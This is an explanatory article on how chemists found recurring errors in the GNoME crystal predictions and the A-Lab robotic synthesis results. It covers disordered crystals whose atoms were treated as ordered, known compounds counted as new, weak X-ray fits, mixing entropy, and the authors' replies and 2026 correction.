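# Repeated mistakes and the expert detection of flawed AI materials predictions

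## What do AI materials systems predict, and what counts as a mistake?

Inorganic crystals are solids, such as salts, oxides and metals, whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern. Batteries, solar cells, pigments and computer chips depend on them. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) is the main record of those that chemists have made and measured. It holds about 200,000 entries, though not all are separate compounds, as Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*.

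On 29 November 2023, *Nature* published two papers on much faster ways of adding to the stock of known materials. In one, researchers at Google DeepMind announced 2.2 million predicted crystal structures. In the other, a Berkeley group reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Within about five months, chemists who had closely examined samples of the results argued that many of the compounds were already known or were not what the papers described. The same few mistakes kept turning up, chiefly that the systems treated crystals in which different elements mix at random as if the elements sat in neat order. That repetition helped a handful of experts judge hundreds of thousands of predictions. It is harder to say whether they could have done so if every mistake had been different. That question matters for any AI system that proposes crystal structures (a generator,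 for short), whether it screens a long list of candidates or produces structures directly.

### Ordered and mixed crystals

A crystal structure describes one small box, the unit cell, whose copies fill the whole crystal when stacked side by side. It gives the size and shape of the box and the element at each position, or site, inside it. In table salt (sodium chloride), sodium and chlorine alternate along three perpendicular directions, so every sodium atom has six chlorine neighbours. Potassium chloride has the same pattern in a slightly larger box.

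When heated together, sodium chloride and potassium chloride can form a single crystal. They mix in any proportion between 505 and 657 °C, according to *Solid-solid phase equilibria in the NaCl-KCl system* (Anwar, Leitold and Peters, 2020). The chlorine atoms keep their places, while each metal site holds either a sodium or a potassium atom at random. For equal amounts, crystallographers write Na₀.₅K₀.₅Cl and give each element a fractional occupancy of one half on the metal site, meaning that any given site has an even chance of holding either element. This is called compositional disorder, although the positions stay regular and only the choice of element varies.

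If the potassium and sodium atoms instead alternate in horizontal layers, the proportions stay the same, but the formula becomes NaKCl₂ and each site always holds one particular element. This is an ordered structure, and the mixed crystal it derives from is its disordered parent. NaKCl₂ is only an illustration, because below 505 °C the real mixture separates into sodium-rich and potassium-rich salt.

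Sorting the metals into layers lowers the crystal's symmetry. In the mixed crystal, all the metal sites are alike on average, so a quarter turn about any edge of the cube leaves the pattern unchanged. In the layered crystal, a quarter turn about a horizontal edge stands the layers on end, which changes the pattern. Of the 48 rotations, reflections and combinations of the two that leave the cubic pattern unchanged, 16 remain. The distance from one metal layer to the next of the same kind also doubles. A crystal's full set of symmetries is called its space group, and the sorted and mixed versions of a compound usually have different space groups. A computer program that compares formulas and symmetries can easily classify them as two materials.

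Some compounds are ordered, with different elements occupying separate sites. Leeman and colleagues mention chalcopyrite, a mineral with separate sites for copper and iron, and the large family of double perovskites. Elements that differ a lot in size or charge tend to occupy separate sites, while similar ones can either separate or share sites. A prediction of an ordered structure can therefore be correct, but it needs evidence.

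### From candidate to claim

A generator supplies a formula and an ordered unit cell. Researchers then compute the crystal's energy with density functional theory (DFT), the standard quantum-mechanical method for solids, which works from electron density. A routine DFT run covers one small cell with a whole atom on every site, in effect at absolute zero. It can handle NaKCl₂ directly, but Na₀.₅K₀.₅Cl requires workarounds that take more computation.

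The energy alone does not show whether a compound will last. What matters is whether the same atoms could lower their energy by regrouping. For NaKCl₂ the obvious comparison is with separate crystals of the two salts:

ΔE = E(NaKCl₂) − [E(NaCl) + E(KCl)]

In theory, the compound should hold together if ΔE is negative and break up if it is positive. With more elements there are more possible products, so researchers plot the energies of all the known phases against composition and join the lowest points from below to form the convex hull. A compound on the hull is stable by this measure. The height of any other compound above the hull, in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom, is the energy it could release by decomposing. This measure depends on the known competitors, so a new low-energy compound can push older ones off the hull, and a competitor with the wrong energy can make a bad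 candidate look good.

Next comes a novelty check, an automatic comparison with databases of known crystals. It can be unclear what counts as a match, for example whether a salt crystal with 10% potassium is the same material as one with 20%. Leeman and colleagues think the answer may vary by field, and ask anyone who claims a new material to explain how it differs from the known ones.

Chemists try to make a few of the candidates. They mix powders of simpler compounds, heat them and examine the product by powder X-ray diffraction (PXRD). X-rays scatter off the layers of atoms and produce strong peaks only at certain angles. The angles depend on the spacing of the layers, and the height of each peak depends on which elements sit where. In Rietveld refinement, the analyst calculates the pattern a model crystal would give and adjusts the model until the calculated pattern fits the measured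 one.

A good fit does not prove the model right, because different crystals can give nearly the same pattern. Layered NaKCl₂ would produce extra peaks because of its doubled spacing, so their absence would rule it out. But X-rays scatter off electrons, so when two metals have similar numbers of them, as iron and chromium do, sorting the metals onto separate sites barely changes the pattern. Leeman and colleagues apply Occam's razor and argue that if a known compound fits the data as well as a new one, the analyst should choose the known compound.

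### GNoME

GNoME (graph networks for materials exploration) is a Google DeepMind system described in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023). It starts from existing crystals and swaps elements. Some swaps replace only part of an element's atoms, which is how NaCl would become NaKCl₂. The researchers generated more than a billion candidates this way. Graph neural networks, which treat atoms as points and near neighbours as links, estimated the energy of each. The researchers then ran DFT on the promising ones and added the results to the training data. Over six rounds, the share of these candidates that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80%. A parallel route, which started from formulas alone and tried 100 random arrangements for each, reached 33%.

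Merchant and colleagues predicted 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to earlier databases. Many of these compete with one another, and 381,000 remained once all of them were on the same hull. The researchers could trace 232,477 of those to partial swaps. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) report 384,870 entries in the public list. Merchant and colleagues judged newness mainly by composition, allowing a swap only if the resulting formula was missing from two large databases of computed crystals. In support of their predictions, they reported 736 matches with experimental structures in the ICSD, 184 of which were discovered after the project began. The open problems they named included configurational entropy (the effect of random mixing on stability) and whether anyone could synthesise the compounds.

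### A-Lab

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that mixes, heats and X-rays powders with little human help. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, gave it 58 targets and reported that it made 41 of them in 17 days. The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystals. The group kept only entries that were absent from the ICSD and were on or within 10 meV per atom of the convex hull. They also removed formulas found in a handbook or in a collection of synthesis recipes from more than 24,000 publications.

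For each target, software trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes. The robots heated each mixture for four hours and took an eight-minute diffraction scan. A neural network identified the compounds in the scan, and an automated Rietveld refinement checked the result. If the target made up more than half of the product, the system stopped; otherwise it planned another recipe.

In January 2026, *Nature* published an *Author Correction* in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that by "new" they had meant new to the platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had accidentally been included in the training data. A manual re-analysis confirmed 36 of the other 40 successes and left four undecided. The corrected paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*,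 drops "novel" from its title and reports 36 successes out of 57 targets. It also counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, on the grounds that the databases represent every compound as ordered. That rule is reasonable for testing whether robots can make a given composition, but much less so for claiming a discovery, because order may be the only difference between the target and a known compound.

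### Four kinds of mistake

Cheetham and Seshadri propose that a predicted material should be credible, novel and useful. A prediction can fail on any of these counts, and a laboratory can also make mistakes.

Some predicted structures did not form. Every attempt by the A-Lab to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ gave LaMnO₃ instead, a well-known compound that DFT places 120 meV per atom above the hull. Szymanski and colleagues explain that La₅Mn₅O₁₆ probably looked stable only because the calculated energy of LaMnO₃ was wrong.

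A known compound can be mistaken for a new one. Leeman and colleagues accept that the A-Lab made CaFe₂P₂O₉ much as predicted, but other chemists had reported the compound before the A-Lab paper came out.

A laboratory can also misidentify its sample, whether or not the prediction is correct. The target Mg₃NiO₄ was an ordered crystal that should give a diffraction peak near 21.1 degrees. The measured pattern lacked this peak, and Leeman and colleagues concluded that the product belonged to a long-studied series of mixed magnesium-nickel oxides. Szymanski and colleagues still list Mg₃NiO₄ among the targets they obtained after regrinding and reheating by hand, and their rule on disordered products allows this.

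Finally, a prediction may be useless. Cheetham and Seshadri give the example of compounds of actinium, an intensely radioactive element so rare that a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of it.

The sorted version of a mixed crystal may count as several of these mistakes or none, depending on the claim. At absolute zero the stable arrangement is the one with the lowest energy, and DFT may be right that this is a sorted one. At higher temperatures it is the one with the lowest free energy, F = E − TS, where E is the energy, T is the temperature and S is the entropy, which grows with the number of ways the atoms can be arranged. A fully random half-and-half mixture lowers F by kT ln 2 for each shared site, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 600 °C that is about 52 meV per site, or 26 meV per atom in the salt example, where half the atoms sit on shared sites. This is more than twice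 the final GNoME networks' average error of 11 meV per atom. A sorted crystal with an energy only 5 or 10 meV per atom below the mixture's would therefore be less stable than the mixture at 600 °C. The mixture's advantage is smaller in crystals where fewer of the atoms share sites.

A calculation can therefore be right that a material is stable at absolute zero and still mislead readers about what a synthesis will produce. Merchant and colleagues calculated stability at absolute zero, but they wrote of "stable materials known to humanity", which most readers would take to mean substances that somebody could make. A disordered product also doesn't permanently refute the prediction of an ordered one. Leeman and colleagues allow that a different synthetic route might yet produce ordered Mg₃NiO₄.

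### Systematic and scattered errors

Systematic errors recur because they share a cause, while scattered errors have no common cause, so finding one reveals little about the rest. Suppose 40 of a generator's 100 published predictions are wrong. The errors are systematic if all 40 are wrong for the same reason, such as assigning two nearly identical metals to separate sites. They are scattered if one prediction relies on an inaccurate energy for a competing material, another contains an impossible charge, and a third repeats a compound from an old journal with its formula written differently.

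An expert who spot-checks ten of the 100 predictions at random should find about four wrong, whether the errors are systematic or scattered, and would draw ten sound ones less than once in 200 tries. If the errors are systematic, the expert can see that all four bad predictions pair similar metals, search the other 90 for the same feature, and pick out most of the remaining 36 bad ones without studying each prediction. If the errors are scattered, the expert has to recognise four different problems rather than the same one four times, and can then infer that a large share of the rest is probably wrong too, but not which ones.

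Real errors can fall between these two cases. Szymanski and colleagues traced the apparent stability of another failed target, YbMoO₄, to a poor choice in how the Materials Project's calculations represent the ytterbium atom, which made the common oxide Yb₂O₃ look less stable than it is. A spot check that included no ytterbium would miss this error, but it is systematic because it affects any other predicted compound that competes with Yb₂O₃.

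## What did the critics of GNoME and A-Lab find, and how did they look?

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, experimental chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, judged GNoME's predictions by reading them, without making any of the compounds or repeating any of the calculations. The full list of 384,870 entries was too long to read, so they read 250 entries from a shorter list, traced ten random entries from the full list back to known crystals, and compared the symmetries of the whole list with those in the ICSD.

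A second group, including Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London, examined the A-Lab's results. The Berkeley researchers had claimed only 43 products, 41 from the robots and two more after people reheated the samples, so the group could check every one.

### The first 250 entries

The shorter list, GNoME Explorer, gives the formula, space group and atomic positions of 2,047 predicted compounds. Cheetham and Seshadri read the first 250, looking for obvious faults. They did not choose these entries at random or count how many had each fault, so this part of their work shows what kinds of mistakes GNoME made but not how often it made them.

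Critics could spot some faults by looking at a single entry. TbSmF₃₀ has one atom of terbium, one of samarium and thirty of fluorine. Each metal atom normally gives up three electrons and each fluorine atom takes one, so the two metals can hold about six fluorines between them. In the predicted crystal, many of the surplus atoms pair up as F₂ molecules, some isolated and others linking the groups of atoms around the metals. Cheetham and Seshadri found neither feature in the literature on fluorides and consider such a crystal highly improbable at ordinary pressure. They also saw other entries with far too many negative ions, and suspect that the calculations handle gases such as fluorine badly. 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* quotes Palgrave on the GNoME entry H₂O₁₁, which Palgrave thinks most high school students could reject.

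TbSmSeO₂ looks more reasonable, and its charges balance, but the predicted structure puts terbium and samarium on separate sites. The two ions have the same charge and almost the same radius, 0.92 and 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), so Cheetham and Seshadri consider it virtually certain that they would mix. If they do, the crystal has the known structure of La₂SeO₂, a lanthanum compound with a slightly larger unit cell. That structure is centrosymmetric, meaning that moving every atom to the opposite side of a central point leaves the pattern unchanged. This operation swaps the two metal sites, so it changes the pattern when one site holds terbium and the other samarium. The predicted structure therefore has a different space group.

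The same reasoning applies to more complicated formulas. TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄ contains four metals, but three of them, terbium, holmium and thulium, are rare earths, which have very similar chemistry. If Ln stands for any of these three, the formula becomes Ln₁₂Co₄, or Ln₃Co, and most rare earths form a compound of that type with cobalt. The holmium one, Ho₃Co, has a cell of 6.92 by 9.29 by 6.21 Å. GNoME's cell has the same dimensions in a different order, 6.14 by 9.23 by 6.89 Å, to within about 1%.

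Cheetham and Seshadri could fault each of these entries separately because they knew which metals mix. Any one entry might still be a rare exception, since some real compounds of this kind do order. They distrusted the whole class because they kept finding such entries, among borides and selenides as well as alloys.

Critics also questioned how useful the predictions were, which led to a count of radioactive compounds in the full list. GNoME Explorer includes 27 compounds of actinium, while the full list has about 6,754. Promethium, actinium and protactinium together account for 18,138 entries, and technetium, neptunium and plutonium for another 23,529. About 11% of the list therefore contains a highly radioactive element that few laboratories could use. These predictions may still be correct, since Merchant and colleagues claimed that the compounds were stable, not that they were useful.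 Such compounds are simple to filter out, and Szymanski and colleagues excluded radioactive and very rare elements before choosing the A-Lab's targets.

### Ten random entries

Cheetham and Seshadri acknowledged that their reading of the Explorer was selective, so they also drew ten entries at random from the full list. They traced all ten to structures in the ICSD. The prediction and the known crystal had the same space group in only one case, and the known crystal usually had the higher symmetry.

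One of the ten was Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁. Hafnium and zirconium are two of the most similar elements, and niobium would probably mix with them in a compound so rich in metal. Counting all three as one element gives 16 atoms to 8 of iridium and 4 of nitrogen, a ratio of 4:2:1. The ICSD contains Zr₄Ir₂N, whose cubic cell has four times the volume of GNoME's. A cubic crystal of this kind can also be drawn with a cell a quarter of the size and angles of 60 degrees, and the angles in GNoME's cell are 59.7 degrees. The two structures are almost the same, so the prediction would be new only if the three metals occupied separate sites in the crystal.

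The entry whose space group did match, Ga₂Nb₂₀Os₈, belongs to a well-known family of alloys called sigma phases. Cheetham and Seshadri were impressed that GNoME could identify new compositions in this family.

The sample is small, but all ten entries had such relatives in the ICSD. If only 74% of the list had them, this would happen in less than 5% of random samples of ten, so the true share is probably higher. A known structure with different elements can be a new compound, so having such a relative does not make a prediction wrong. The sample mainly shows that new types of structure are rare in the list.

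### The symmetry of the whole list

Cheetham and Seshadri saw so many structures with improbably low symmetry that they tallied the space groups of all 384,870 entries in GNoME's list. In the ICSD, the two most common space groups, Pnma and P2₁/c, each account for about 8% of structures. In GNoME's list, they account for 1.56% and 0.7%, respectively.

GNoME's four most common space groups (Pm, P1, Amm2 and Cm) all lack a centre of symmetry, and together they account for just over a third of its entries. P1, which has no symmetry except the repetition of the cell, accounts for 10.2%. Only one of the 24 most common space groups in the ICSD lacks a centre of symmetry, and it accounts for 1% of structures there.

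This comparison uses every entry and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of a particular compound. It requires many predictions, because a single crystal with low symmetry is unremarkable. But it does not identify the bad entries or establish the cause. Many crystals lose symmetry when they cool, and DFT describes them at absolute zero, so some of the difference might be real. Cheetham and Seshadri considered this and found no evidence of it in the entries they had examined. They mainly attribute the difference to predictions that put atoms in an ordered arrangement when in reality the atoms would mix. They base this explanation on individual cases such as TbSmSeO₂.

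### Google DeepMind's reply

Google DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all the claims in the GNoME paper. It said that scientists elsewhere had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials, and that GNoME was designed to put different elements into known structures.

The point about design is a fair answer to part of the criticism. Finding new compositions for known structures is ordinary and useful chemistry, and Cheetham and Seshadri wrote that GNoME's overall compositions were credible and the underlying approach sound. But the point about design doesn't help with TbSmSeO₂, where the predicted arrangement of the atoms is doubtful. The independent syntheses show that some predictions are right, but they cannot show what share of the list is right, because chemists choose what to make and the compounds are not a random sample of the predictions.

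The two sides also disagree about what counts as a material. Cheetham and Seshadri call a compound a material only once it has shown some use, and by that standard GNoME had reported none. The GNoME paper's few examples of possible uses were lithium-ion conductors, which might serve in solid-state batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri object that these contain ions such as telluride and iodide, which let lithium move easily but break down at the voltages a battery needs. They found no strikingly novel compounds in the lists, although they expected that there were some.

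### How the critics re-examined the A-Lab

Palgrave began posting objections on X within days of the A-Lab paper's publication and also wrote to *Nature*, according to VentureBeat. Schoop then proposed a fuller joint analysis, according to Chemistry World (2024). The analysis appeared in a journal in March 2024.

Leeman and colleagues worked from the plots in the A-Lab paper's supplement. Their software had trouble tracing the green dots that marked the measurements, so they traced the calculated pattern and the difference between calculation and measurement, then added the two to reconstruct the measured pattern. They then ran Rietveld refinements in GSAS-II, the program the A-Lab had used.

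The A-Lab critics acknowledge that the recovered data were worse than the originals and that they had to estimate peak shapes without knowing the instrument's settings. They do not call their fits definitive. They published new fits for 11 of the 43 products. For most of the others, they listed known compounds whose peaks roughly matched, because they thought the Berkeley group had to prove its own claims. Poor data matter most where a faint peak decides the question, and much less where the A-Lab's model missed a tall peak altogether or the published structure differed from the predicted one.

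In their main tally, Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four faults in 35 of the 36 products that the A-Lab paper classed as full successes because the target made up more than half of the sample. There are also 36 successes in the 2026 correction, but they are a different set.

| Fault | Products affected, out of 36 | Example | What an expert needs to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fits the measured pattern very badly | 18 | KBaPrWO₆ | One plot |
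| The structure used for the fit is not the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄ | Two structure files for one compound |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are in order, and a mixed version is already known | 24 | MgTi₂NiO₆ | One compound and its literature |
| Other chemists had already reported the compound | 3 | MnAgO₂ | One literature search |

The counts add up to 53 because many products had more than one fault. Only CaFe₂P₂O₉ had none.

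An expert could find each of these faults in one product, but the critics needed the whole set to learn that the most common was missing evidence of order, which affected two thirds of the claimed successes. They examined every A-Lab product, so this figure is a full count. It does not apply directly to GNoME. Leeman and colleagues looked at only a small fraction of GNoME's list, where they noticed similar problems, and they wrote that the wider concern needed more work.

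Eight of the 36 had a bad fit but neither of the last two faults. For these eight, the critics could show that the evidence was too weak to support the claim, but could not firmly establish what the robots had made.

The bad fits also cast doubt on whether some targets had reached the one-half threshold. The published model for Ba₂ZrSnO₆ left several clear peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with four known substances. They estimated that the sample was 44% BaSnO₃ and 21% BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃, and that the rest was tin oxide and zirconium oxide, two of the starting powders. Only BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃, already known as a mixed crystal, had the target's proportions of elements.

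### Evidence against order, and no evidence for it

The most common fault covers two situations. For some products, the X-ray pattern contradicts the predicted order. An ordered version of Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂, one of the seven partial successes, should produce a very strong peak at 17.9 degrees, but the measured pattern has none there. The pattern for Mg₃NiO₄ also lacks a predicted peak, and the size of its cell gives a further clue. In mixed magnesium-nickel oxides, the cell edge shrinks steadily as nickel replaces magnesium, from 4.214 Å with no nickel to 4.172 Å with no magnesium. The A-Lab's product measured 4.203 Å, about a quarter of the way along, as expected for a random mixture of three parts magnesium to one part nickel.

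Szymanski and colleagues claimed to have made the ordered compound Mg₃NiO₄, but the two metals are mixed in the structure file they published. They disclosed in the methods section that when a fit was poor and they suspected disorder, they refined a mixed version of the target and still counted a success. Leeman and colleagues list this as a separate fault because it changes the prediction to suit the measurement.

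For other products, such as MgTi₂NiO₆, the X-ray data could not distinguish the predicted compound from a known one. Halving the formula gives Mg₀.₅Ni₀.₅TiO₃, a known compound with the structure of the mineral ilmenite, in which magnesium and nickel share one kind of site. In the predicted version, each metal has its own site, an arrangement that adds no new peaks to the X-ray pattern and only slightly changes the heights of the existing ones. Leeman and colleagues fitted the A-Lab's pattern adequately with the known compound and 2% nickel oxide. They concluded that the A-Lab had probably made the known compound, since nothing in the data required a new one.

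That conclusion rests on Occam's razor. Leeman and colleagues accept that very careful measurement of peak heights might still reveal order in MgTi₂NiO₆, and claim only that the A-Lab paper gave no evidence of it. An ordered MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ would produce an extra peak at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10 degrees and so could not have shown it.

### Five versions of an old pigment

Five of the A-Lab's successes were lead antimony oxides with the pyrochlore structure, which has two kinds of metal site. Lead fills one kind, and antimony shares the other with a third metal (tin, zirconium, hafnium, iron or indium). The Materials Project predicted structures with antimony and the third metal on separate sites. Cascales and co-workers had reported pyrochlores with each of the five metals in 1985 and 1986, and in all of them antimony and the third metal were mixed at random.

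The predicted and known crystals nearly coincide except in which element is where. Leeman and colleagues compared their cell edges and found values of 10.585 and 10.589 Å for the indium compound. Even for the tin compound, the worst match, the edges differed by only 0.5%. An X-ray pattern could hardly distinguish the predicted, sorted version of either compound from the known, mixed one, because indium, tin and antimony have 49, 50 and 51 electrons and scatter X-rays almost equally. The critics refitted all five patterns with the known mixed structures and concluded that the robots had probably made those.

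A search of the 1980s literature could rule out each of the five pyrochlores as a new compound, but together they also show repetition in the A-Lab's work. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not among the critics, told Chemistry World that many of the A-Lab's patterns were identical because the robots had made several variants of the same compound with one metal swapped for another. The A-Lab treated each new formula as a new compound. The repetition also affects how to interpret the critics' total of 24 products without evidence of order. The five pyrochlores count separately in that total, although they come from one structure and one series of earlier papers. Another four of the 24 are phosphates that share a single structure type.

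Leeman and colleagues concluded that the robots had made three of the 58 targets as predicted, a success rate of 5%, and that none of the three was new.

### The Berkeley group's replies

Gerbrand Ceder, who heads the Berkeley group, answered Palgrave's first objections in a LinkedIn post in December 2023. According to VentureBeat, the post offered new evidence that the products contained the right elements. Ceder had "no doubt" that a human could produce better refinements, but wrote that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. In a later statement that Leeman and colleagues quote, the group argued that the A-Lab can quickly show which substances can be made and leave people to refine the recipes. The critics reject this because, in their view, the data did not prove that the robots had made the predicted substances.

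Szymanski and colleagues formally responded in January 2026, more than two years after the paper, with an *Author Correction*. They thank the correspondents who raised the problems and narrow "new" to mean new to the platform, which concedes the main point about novelty.

In the revised supplement, Szymanski and colleagues list any earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for each of the 57 remaining targets. They found such reports for 38 of the 42 compounds that they still counted as made or possibly made, including the two that needed reheating, but for only six of the 15 that the laboratory failed to make. The laboratory therefore made at most four of the 13 targets without an earlier report, and at most 38 of the 44 with one.

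This pattern appears only when the products are considered together. It suggests that the high success rate came largely from compounds that chemists had already shown could be made. It does not prove that the robots would do badly on truly new compounds, since 13 targets is a small sample and some of them may be impossible to make.

The list also includes some corrections to the critics' claims. Leeman and colleagues knew of no earlier mixed phosphate-vanadate like Mn₂VPO₇, but Szymanski and colleagues found one from 2000. The critics also classified KNaTi₂(PO₅)₂ as a case of missed disorder. That looks doubtful, because in 1991 Crennell and colleagues concluded from neutron and X-ray measurements that its sodium and potassium were mostly or completely ordered. If so, the prediction was correct but not new.

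In the correction, the researchers also concede that four identifications are undecided, because the target's pattern is too close to that of other known compounds. They had manually re-analysed each product to check whether known substances other than the target could explain its peaks, and independent reviewers assessed this work. The researchers also accept that many samples contained prominent by-products.

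The A-Lab team removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ because of the training data. Leeman and colleagues had argued against it for a different reason, that it was a mixed compound known since 1970, and the correction does not address this argument.

Szymanski and colleagues reject the critics' broader conclusion that the laboratory mostly failed to make its targets. They maintain that in 36 cases no satisfactory fit is possible without the target. This appears to contradict the finding by Leeman and colleagues that at least 40 of the 43 products could be explained without the predicted compounds, but much of the conflict comes from how each side defines the target. Szymanski and colleagues count a mixed version if it has the same overall composition and basic structure, so by their rule the known ilmenite Mg₀.₅Ni₀.₅TiO₃ is a successful MgTi₂NiO₆. Leeman and colleagues consider it a different material, since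 atomic order can change a compound's magnetism, conductivity and performance as a catalyst.

The two sides still disagree about whether some samples contained the right compound in any form. Leeman and colleagues fitted the pattern of K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃ with K₂Ti₂(PO₄)₃ and separate chromium oxide, which would mean that little or no chromium had entered the phosphate. They also thought it impossible to tell from the X-rays whether calcium had entered three other phosphates, and they dismissed the fits for KBaPrWO₆ and KBaGdWO₆ as meaningless. The correction leaves only four identifications undecided, so the two sides must disagree about some of these six.

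The manual re-analysis used the original eight-minute X-ray scans, so it could not recover information missing from those scans. Measuring which elements a sample contains does not conclusively identify the substances in a mixture either, because the result is an average over all of them. The critics recommend making purer samples, and for some of the phosphates they suggest neutron diffraction, which can distinguish certain metals that look alike in X-ray diffraction.

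## Why did the same mistakes keep recurring?

The A-Lab and GNoME did different jobs but relied on the same kind of calculation. Merchant and colleagues trained GNoME's first networks on about 69,000 entries from the Materials Project, which also supplied the A-Lab's targets. They ran DFT with nearly the same settings as the Materials Project, updating only the way five elements are represented. Anything those calculations leave out is missing from every prediction in both projects. The most important omission was the random mixing of atoms, and neither the novelty checks nor the automated X-ray analysis was well suited to revealing it.

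### DFT and the entropy of mixing

A DFT cell has one whole atom on every site and repeats without end, so the order in a prediction such as TbSmSeO₂ is an assumption of the calculation rather than a result. A bigger cell can imitate a random mixture, but then researchers have to pick one arrangement or average over many. Two elements can share eight sites equally in 70 ways and 32 sites in about 600 million. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (Peng and Zhong, 2026) describes a shortcut that replaces both elements with a fictitious average atom, which needs only one calculation but ignores differences in local surroundings. Leeman and colleagues trace work on another method to the 1950s, and as far as they know the Materials Project uses none of these methods. Cheetham and Seshadri accept that the better methods need too much computation for a search the size of GNoME's.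 *Matbench Discovery* (2023), a test for models that predict stability, also omits entropy, describing it as "prohibitive to calculate in high-throughput workflows".

The figure of kT ln 2 for each shared site comes from counting arrangements. If two elements share N sites equally, the number of arrangements is W = N!/[(N/2)!]², and the entropy is S = k ln W. For large N this approaches k ln 2 per shared site. At 1,273 K (1,000 °C, an ordinary furnace temperature for oxides), the mixture's free energy falls by

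kT ln 2 = 0.0862 meV/K × 1,273 K × 0.693 ≈ 76 meV per shared site.

MgTi₂NiO₆ has ten atoms in its formula, and two of them, magnesium and nickel, can share sites. The entropy from mixing them lowers the free energy by 2 × 76 / 10, or about 15 meV per atom. The sorted arrangement is therefore more stable at this temperature only if its energy is more than 15 meV per atom below the mixture's.

When the elements occur in unequal amounts, the gain per site is −kT Σ x ln x, where x is each element's share of the sites. The table applies this formula to five predictions the critics discussed.

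| Predicted compound | Elements likely to mix | Shared sites, out of all atoms | Gain per shared site at 1,273 K (meV) | Gain per atom (meV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcEr₃B₂₄ | Ac, Er | 4 of 28 | 62 | 9 |
| MgTi₂NiO₆ | Mg, Ni | 2 of 10 | 76 | 15 |
| TbSmSeO₂ | Tb, Sm | 2 of 5 | 76 | 30 |
| Mg₃NiO₄ | Mg, Ni | 4 of 8 | 62 | 31 |
| Dy₆Y₂Ho₁₁Lu(Cd₃Ru)₂ | Dy, Y, Ho, Lu | 20 of 28 | 117 | 84 |

These figures are for ideal mixing, in which every arrangement of atoms has the same energy and is equally likely. Peng and Zhong stress that real materials rarely behave this way. Atoms of some elements tend to sit next to each other, so a mixture keeps some local order and its entropy falls short of the ideal value. The figures also leave out differences in how the atoms vibrate.

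The gain from mixing grows with temperature. If the sorted form of MgTi₂NiO₆ were 5 meV per atom lower in energy than the mixture, the mixture would still be more stable above about 145 °C. Metal atoms in an oxide hardly move at that temperature, so a mixture that formed in the furnace would stay mixed as it cooled.

Laboratory results are consistent with this. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) chose 34 three-element compounds that public databases list on or near the convex hull, and melted the elements together in an electric arc. They classed ten of the products as disordered parents of the predicted structures, though for three of these the X-ray data fitted the predicted order equally well. They then held several samples at 1,000 °C for a week, but the predicted order still did not appear in Hf₂MoIr or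 Sc₃Pd₂Cu. At that temperature, ideal mixing of the elements that stayed mixed would lower the free energy of these two compounds by about 38 and 35 meV per atom, so the disordered form may be the stable one. The order may also need more than a week to develop, or may not be stable at any temperature.

Order sometimes survives. In YAl₃Cu₂, aluminium and copper mostly took their predicted sites, and a random model fitted the data clearly worse.

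### Databases without mixtures

According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, about half of the entries in the ICSD contain some form of site disorder. Leeman and colleagues point out that the Materials Project contains no compositionally disordered crystals, and the ICSD itself lacks many known ones. A novelty check against a database of ordered crystals therefore cannot match an ordered prediction to its disordered parent.

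Merchant and colleagues chose to compare formulas because programs that match structures can overlook near-duplicates. Comparing formulas works for ordered compounds, but a mixture can take a range of proportions, and chemists usually report only a few of them. A new ratio of terbium to samarium therefore produces a new formula even if it adds nothing to what chemists know about the mixture.

The gap also affects predicted stability. A convex hull built from ordered cells has no entry for the known mixed crystal Mg₀.₅Ni₀.₅TiO₃, so the predicted MgTi₂NiO₆ could not be matched to that crystal or compared with it in energy.

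Treating disordered crystals as ordered probably also inflated GNoME's count of new structure types. Merchant and colleagues reported more than 45,500 new prototypes, or basic structural patterns, compared with 8,000 in the Materials Project. Some of the 45,500 may be old patterns with the sites relabelled, because assigning the mixed atoms of a familiar crystal to separate sites can produce a pattern that no collection of ordered crystals contains.

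Experts who know about the problem can still miss earlier work. Di Gianluca and colleagues screened out known compounds mainly with the databases' labels. The Materials Project labelled YSnCu "theoretical", although the ICSD contains it. A later, more thorough search found earlier reports of YSnCu and two other products, and a 1974 paper that listed the composition of a fourth.

Known relatives of the A-Lab's products were easy to find by other means. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes an automatic comparison of crystals by their geometry, which found close matches in the ICSD for all 43 products within a few seconds. It matched Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ with ZnCr₂O₄, which has the same formula except that iron replaces some of the chromium in the A-Lab's product. Crystals with similar geometry can still be different materials. For example, the program paired Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂ with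 an oxide of titanium, zirconium and zinc. But a chemist with a list of these matches would have known which compounds to rule out.

### Fitting only the target

The A-Lab's software had access to known compounds. For each target, the researchers trained the software's neural network on simulated X-ray patterns of the target and of ICSD entries made from the same elements. But the automated refinement only adjusted models of the compounds that the network had selected. It did not test whether a known compound would fit better in the target's place. Szymanski and colleagues made that comparison only later, by hand.

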